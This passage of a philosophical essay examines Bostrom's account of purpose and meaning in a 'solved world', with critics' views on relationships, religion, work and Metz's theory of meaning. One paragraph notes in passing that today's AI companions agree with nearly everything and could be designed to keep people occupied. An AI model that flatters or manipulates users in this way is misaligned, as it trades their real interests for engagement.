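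Few people play in a World Cup, though. Alexander asks whether utopians could make a unique contribution that directly affects many living people, and answers "Maybe not". He adds that most people do not make such a contribution now.

### Religion once its truth is known

Alexander doubts that religious ritual, the book's answer to the strictest objectors, would last in a solved world. Vastly more intelligent people might work out which religion is true. If the answer were atheism, the plan would fail. If one religion were true, believers would know exactly what each act of worship achieves, and going to church would be like doing their taxes. Alexander also wonders how people whose needs are all met could pray, and how they could atone if neurotechnology could remove their sinfulness.

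Even taxes give people something they have to do. If God wanted each believer to come to church in person, believers would be in A's position and God in B's, and certainty would strengthen their purpose. They would still have a reason to go, though they would lose faith and mystery, which may be most of what they value in worship. Atheism would do more damage, but not to everyone who keeps a ritual. Someone who fasts on Yom Kippur because her grandparents did can continue without believing in God. Confession looks more vulnerable, because people who had edited out their faults would have little to confess.

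### Whether people will still want each other

All of these human ties depend on people continuing to want things from one another, and Bostrom is not sure they will. He told Bi that relationships are "one of the more plausible places" where purpose might survive technological maturity. But his reason applies to existing relationships, which are valuable partly because they continue a bond with a particular person. People born later might form their closest bonds with machines.

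On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Bostrom said that most people's first reaction is that spending time with real people is much better than spending it with AI companions, and he wondered whether this is a generational prejudice of "us old fogies". Greenberg replied that conversation would lose much of its meaning for him if the other party were not conscious. Bostrom thought that people might forget about that question once they were used to AI companions, and that some of these companions might be conscious anyway. He also thought they might be better friends, just as some humans are better friends than others. He does not recommend this future, but wants to find out whether the initial "yuck" makes sense.

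In experiments, people prefer human company, but not very strongly. On his website, Inzlicht, one of the psychologists behind the research on effort, describes four studies by Joshua Wenger's team in which participants chose whether to receive an empathetic response from a human or from ChatGPT. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time. In other research he describes, even people who said they preferred human responses found the AI's replies more empathetic and better at making them feel heard. Zohar and colleagues report that such ratings drop once people learn they are talking to an AI. These studies concern single replies, though, while the attachments Bostrom has in mind would develop over years.

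Zohar and colleagues see a danger in AI companions that are too easy to get along with. Loneliness prompts people to call a friend or accept an invitation, and a companion that soothes it may remove that prompt. Real friends also disagree and need help at inconvenient times, whereas today's AI companions agree with nearly everything. The fifth ring's purposes come from what others ask of a person, so a companion that asks for nothing cannot provide one. A conscious AI might sincerely want its human friend to make it a present, and so could take the place of B. But if its designers had given it that wish to keep that person occupied, the purpose would be as contrived as the Everest pledge.

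### Quiet values

Bostrom suspects that people also have many reasons for acting that they now barely notice. He calls these quiet values and compares them to stars, which the sun's brightness hides during the day. The sun stands for urgent needs, such as fighting injustice and preventing pain. If people had dealt with all of these needs, they might notice subtler reasons, such as honoring ancestors, upholding traditions and giving a beautiful shape to their lives and relationships. Bostrom thinks it would be appropriate for people in a solved world to give these reasons more weight, just as pupils widen at night to let in more light.

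Many of these purposes are aesthetic, and Bostrom points out that the aesthetic significance of a thing often depends on who made it, why and how. If people's lives became more like artworks, people would often have to do things "on our own steam" to express what they wanted. Cuthbertson quotes a passage of the book in which Bostrom imagines days arranged so artfully that they become "little masterpieces all in themselves".

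The comparison with stars explains how people could overlook such reasons, but it does not show that the reasons exist. Utopians who felt a strong duty to their ancestors might be noticing something their busy predecessors missed. Or they might have so little to do that they treat trifles as important, much as people who have run out of interesting art might lower their standards. People with jobs and children already tend graves and keep promises to the dead, which is some evidence for the first possibility. It is much less clear that there are enough such reasons to fill a whole life, especially a very long one.

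## Whether such a life would be meaningful

Even if people in a solved world found enough purposes to fill their days, their lives might still lack meaning. Philosophers call whatever makes a life significant, as distinct from pleasant or busy, "meaning in life". A purpose, as Bostrom defined it on the podcast, is a worthwhile goal that takes sustained effort to reach, and a person can have one without the other. The philosopher Harvey Lederman (2025), in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, recalls the nineteenth-century British mathematician William Shanks. Shanks spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers, calculating in the mornings and checking in the afternoons. By the 1940s a machine could produce the table in a day. Shanks had a purpose, but it is harder to say how much meaning the table gave his life. An old woman who has brought up a family, on the other hand, may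 have nothing left she needs to do, yet few people would say that her life had lost its meaning.

Bostrom distinguishes purpose from meaning in the book, though he sometimes groups them together elsewhere, as when he told Clearer Thinking that future lives might have "less purpose and meaning". The distinction matters because people who lost nearly all their purposes could still lead meaningful lives if meaning has some other source. Merely feeling that their lives were meaningful would not be enough, since utopians could produce that feeling at will.

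### Metz's requirement

A theory by Thaddeus Metz, a prominent scholar of meaning in life, creates the main difficulty for Bostrom. Hammerton reports that Bostrom accepts what follows from it for deep utopia. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A meaningful life requires an orientation toward the good that actually produces value in the world.
2. People whose effort is entirely redundant do not produce value.
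3. So the lives of people in deep utopia lack something that a meaningful life requires.

The first premise fits the way people judge famous lives. Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin saved thousands of people, perhaps millions. Lederman imagines historians learning that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Fleming, and thinks that Fleming's life would be no worse, because what mattered was the suffering he relieved. This should comfort scientists who fear that machines will make every discovery before they do, but it does not help the utopians, who have no diseases left to cure.

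The second premise is less secure, because redundant effort can still produce something. A man who bakes bread for his neighbors has fed them, even if a machine would have fed them otherwise. He produced no value only if we count just the difference between what happened and what would have happened without him. By that standard, many people produce little value now. If one nurse turns down a job, another usually takes it, and someone else would probably have discovered penicillin eventually. Still, the standard has some force in a solved world, where the machine's bread would be better and the baker's neighbors would be slightly worse off because of his efforts. Bostrom says the same of children whose parents insist on raising them themselves.

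The fifth ring, sociocultural entanglement, suggests a way to meet even this strict standard. This is an inference from Bostrom's remarks about relationships, and Hammerton does not report it among Bostrom's replies to Metz. If a grandmother wants her grandson to visit, a robot in his place could not give her what she wants, so his visit produces value that would not otherwise exist. Bostrom told Bi that replacing a parent with a robot would end a relationship worth continuing. If so, a parent who stays also produces something no machine could. The second premise is then false of anyone whom other people want in particular.

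Lederman goes further and questions whether loving parents would hand their children over to machines at all. The needs people meet in caring for one another are often small, and he thinks the value of helping might well outweigh the benefit of having a robot do it better. A defender of Metz could reply that visits and bedtime stories are too slight to make a whole life meaningful, but that reply doesn't apply to bringing up a child, which takes many years and matters a great deal to the child.

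### Loving the good

Bostrom challenges the first premise. According to Hammerton, he argues that people can orient themselves toward the good by being virtuous and by loving and appreciating the good around them. He adds that deep utopia would give them better opportunities to do this than the present world does, and asks why that would not be enough to make their lives meaningful.

A doctor who wakes up to find that every disease has a cure will be glad if she cares about her patients, even though her career is over. "What stranger narcissism could there be", Lederman asks, than to regret the end of other people's suffering because it removes the chance to be a hero? His question makes Metz's requirement look less attractive, since under that requirement a good person's life has more meaning when there is more trouble to put right. But it does not refute Metz, because the doctor can sincerely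 welcome the cures and still have lost something by them.

People need to understand something before they can appreciate it, which creates a difficulty for Bostrom. Lederman shares the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter's fear that superintelligence will be "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches". Lederman describes his own research as a little backwater, yet he feels part of humanity's effort to advance knowledge because he can follow enough of what others are doing. He doubts that he could follow the machines' projects well enough to feel part of them. If the greatest goods in a solved world were beyond human understanding, people could love them only from a distance. Bostrom can answer that people would enhance their minds, and that much of what is good, such as a friend's happiness, would be as easy to appreciate as it is now.

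A love of the good that never requires sacrifice may also seem shallow. Today people show that they care about others by giving up time, money or safety for them, which utopians would rarely have to do. Their love could still be real, in the sense that they would make sacrifices if anyone needed them, but they would rarely be able to test this.

Bostrom builds the idea into a theory of his own, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Hammerton says it combines familiar elements of other theories in a somewhat original way. Going by the ordinary sense of the words, an encompassing purpose takes in most of a life, and a transcendental one lies beyond a person's everyday concerns. A nun's devotion to God would fit both descriptions. Hammerton says the theory's most important feature for deep utopia is that a life can be meaningful without actively producing good, for example by virtuously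 loving and appreciating the good.

If by "purpose" Bostrom means a goal that only sustained effort can reach, his theory of meaning also faces the purpose problem, and loving the good must be a goal with no shortcut. In one sense it has no shortcut, because a machine cannot love a man's wife for him. But in a plastic utopia, a machine could alter his brain so that he loved her more. The theory needs an account of whether love produced this way would be virtuous, or whether people have to work at it.

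Hammerton objects that Bostrom does not systematically defend the theory against its competitors. Bostrom shows that at least one plausible theory allows highly meaningful lives in utopia, but someone who finds Metz convincing has no reason yet to switch. Hammerton suggests that Bostrom might answer that he never meant to go deeply into the technicalities of value theory. That would excuse the omission, but the defense would still be missing. Metz called the book "insightful, clever, important" in a comment on Bostrom's page for it, though this does not show whether he accepts the reply.

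### Whether meaning depends on work

The philosopher Miloš Agatonović (2025) criticizes Bostrom's thought experiment, arguing that meaning and values in human life are intrinsically connected to work and that Bostrom overlooks this connection. Lederman finds an elaborate version of this idea in notebooks that Karl Marx kept in 1844. Marx held that by producing things to meet one another's needs, people come to recognize others in themselves and so realize their human nature. On that view, a world without needed work would prevent people from becoming fully human.

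Bostrom does consider what people lose when they stop working. McCluskey reports that he cites retirement and the absence of child labor as kinds of unemployment that nobody considers failures. If meaning depended on having a job, a six-year-old's life would be meaningless. Agatonović could reply that the child will work one day and that the retired already have, but then the connection between work and meaning is looser than "intrinsic" implies.

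Many people would also lose little meaning if they lost their jobs. In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (2026), David Chapman says that work is meaningful only for a minority. Many others enjoy the company but not the tasks, and Chapman thinks they could keep the company in something like a much improved village life. Lederman mentions Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who could not find a job that left him time for himself. Luo cycled to Tibet and back and started reading philosophy. In 2021, his post "Lying Flat is Justice" caught on with overworked young people in China.

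Work in Marx's sense is broader than employment, so bad jobs don't refute his view. Someone can hate factory work and still need to be useful to others. Cycling to Tibet is hard and may be very rewarding, but nobody else needed Luo to do it. The disagreement is again about whether a meaningful life must benefit other people. Marx, like Metz, would have to consider how much good people could still do for those who want them in particular.

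### Whether other goods could make up the difference

Bostrom also argues that even if life in deep utopia had less meaning, it could be so rich in the goods of the first four rings, from pleasure to artificial purpose, that people would be better off overall. Hammerton quotes Bostrom's phrase "heartrending beauty" for the experiences that would fill such lives with pleasure.

Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh these goods against one another, which anyone would need to know to decide whether the exchange was worth it. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on the weighting. Let *P* be the pleasure and richness of a life and *M* its meaning. Suppose a good life today scores 5 on each, and a utopian life scores 20 for *P* and 1 for *M*.

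| How the goods combine | Life today | Utopian life |
|---|---|---|
| *P* + *M* | 10 | 21 |
| *P* × *M* | 25 | 20 |

If goods such as pleasure and meaning add up, the utopian is far better off. If they multiply, so that pleasure is worth more in a meaningful life, the utopian is worse off, and a life with no meaning would be worth nothing however pleasant it was. Bostrom therefore needs a reason to think that the goods add up. If they do, and the gains are enormous, he does not need exact weights.

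Lederman reaches a similar conclusion to Bostrom's without a formula. He compares the end of needed work to the decline of the dialects of Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps. The dialects have words for every stage in preparing a chestnut, and above one village each hundred-yard stretch of the path to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people now drive up too fast to use the names. Their grandparents grieve for the loss but do not want to return to a time when they could not be sure of a meal. Lederman expects to grieve for work in the same way, but he thinks love, friendship and new works of art would more than make up for losing it.

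The villagers' judgment deserves respect because they have lived both before and after the change. But they gave up much less than the utopians would, since a family that stops speaking its dialect still has children to feed and neighbors who need help.

Lucas Scripter (2026) argues that some losses may be impossible to make up, in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, which cites both Bostrom's book and Lederman's essay. He disputes the common reply that people who lose their jobs can find meaning in families, hobbies or civic life. He accepts that these are rich sources of meaning but denies that they replace what was lost, because activities get their meaning from the history of a particular life and community. A translator who loses her profession after thirty years may come to love pottery, but that does not give her back the work through which she came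 to understand herself.

Scripter writes about a transitional period in which some people have lost their work but many others still have it. His argument therefore applies most strongly to people who grew up expecting others to need them. Lederman counts himself among them, and sympathizes with the Go champion Lee Sedol, who said after losing to Google's AI that his "entire world was collapsing". Lederman expects younger people to adapt, and points out that chess has never been more popular, more than twenty years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov. So Bostrom's fallback is more convincing for people born into a solved world than for those who live through its arrival. If a solved world came as soon after advanced AI as Bostrom thinks it might, a great many people would live through the change.

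### Whose values, and whose imagination

Several critics doubt that the question of meaning is a good one. Robin Hanson objects that future minds will not share Bostrom's values, and this objection applies to meaning too. He notes that Bostrom says little about honor, the pleasure of hearing conquered enemies lament, or having descendants as numerous as the stars, all of which people in other ages might have wanted from paradise. He compares the error to a Soviet hope that aliens would be communists because they were very intelligent.

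How much this matters depends on what meaning is. If a life gets its meaning from what the person living it values, then future people may have meaningful lives by their own standards, and present-day fears about purpose are irrelevant. But if meaning requires producing value, as Metz holds, a change of attitude will not supply it, and future people could be content with lives that lack meaning. Lederman quotes a more cheerful version of Hanson's point from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought that life without hunting would be meaningless. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who gave up hunting still had to farm.

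Davis thinks that people who lived to see a solved world would want to change themselves, and that most of its inhabitants would not be human for long. She complains that Bostrom never explores how other kinds of being would fare there, though he does approach the subject in one of the book's stories, which Alexander summarizes. A rich man leaves his fortune for the benefit of a space heater, and the trustees give the heater an AI that gradually becomes superintelligent. At the end, a character asks whether it would have been right to respect the heater's wishes if it had asked to remain a heater. The same question arises for people, because a future can be wonderful for the beings who live in it without being good for the people who had to become them.

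Bostrom concedes part of Hanson's case. He told Clearer Thinking that life in a solved world might require people to give up some of their values or rethink them in a fairly fundamental way. He can add that people alive now still have to choose a direction, and have only their own values to guide them. Stephen Cave, academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, makes a similar case in *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), starting from the turmoil of the twentieth century. He argues that averting an apocalypse is not enough and that society must decide what it wants advanced AI to change. He recommends a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope", and Hanson's objection is a good reason for the humility.

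Alexander doubts that he could write a convincing story about deep utopians, which also bears on whether their lives would be meaningful. He can imagine some ingredients, such as sports, communities and rituals, but not how they would fit together in a world without limits. He is especially frustrated that Bostrom put so much fiction into the book but, as far as he can tell, set none of it in deep utopia. Davis reports that Bostrom acknowledges the problem. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that the present world without childhood leukemia is easy to imagine and obviously better, but that as improvements accumulate the picture stops being attractive, much like the results of repeated plastic surgery. People's goals come from their present situation, he explained, so a life in which none of those goals applies seems to belong to somebody else.

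This is a reasonable explanation, but it weakens the case for optimism, since people who cannot picture a life are poorly placed to say it would be good. The doubt is more serious for meaning than for happiness. If a life is meaningful partly because of its shape, with struggles that lead somewhere, then the absence of a story could be a defect in the life itself. Lederman comes closest to answering Alexander when he proposes "self-fashioning", the work of becoming a particular person with one's own patience, humor, rage and tastes. He considers this a real purpose that no machine can take away. It could give a life a shape, though utopians who can edit their characters at will might find it hard to feel they had earned the result.

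McCluskey would prefer Bostrom to question the demand for purpose. He reports that Bostrom briefly mentions Eastern cultures that discourage attachment to purpose, and he thinks this is a stronger argument than the book's main points. If people can live well without caring whether they have a purpose, utopians may not need defenses against purposelessness. But people can give up their attachment to purpose and still have purposes. Buddhist monks follow demanding disciplines, and Lederman cites a Buddhist text in which seeing that all things are impermanent leads a person away from suffering. Anyone who wants that insight has to reach it personally, even if others already have. These traditions may therefore be as useful to Bostrom for supplying purposes as for discouraging attachment to them.

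Chapman develops a similar thought, starting from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction of a Singularity, a point at which computers far more intelligent than people make the future impossible to foresee. Some people fear that nothing would be left to hope for afterward. Chapman replies that hope distracts people from the world they actually live in, and that "Meaning is only ever right here and right now". He does not expect much meaning to disappear, and thinks people might find such a world far more meaningful than this one. He argues that meanings fade all the time and that new ones have always replaced them.

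But they have done so in a world where people always needed one another's work, so the record is only a rough guide to a world where they do not. Much of what people find meaningful also involves more than the present. Chapman's view fits a shared meal or a walk in the hills better than it fits raising a child, which parents value partly for the sake of the adult the child will become.
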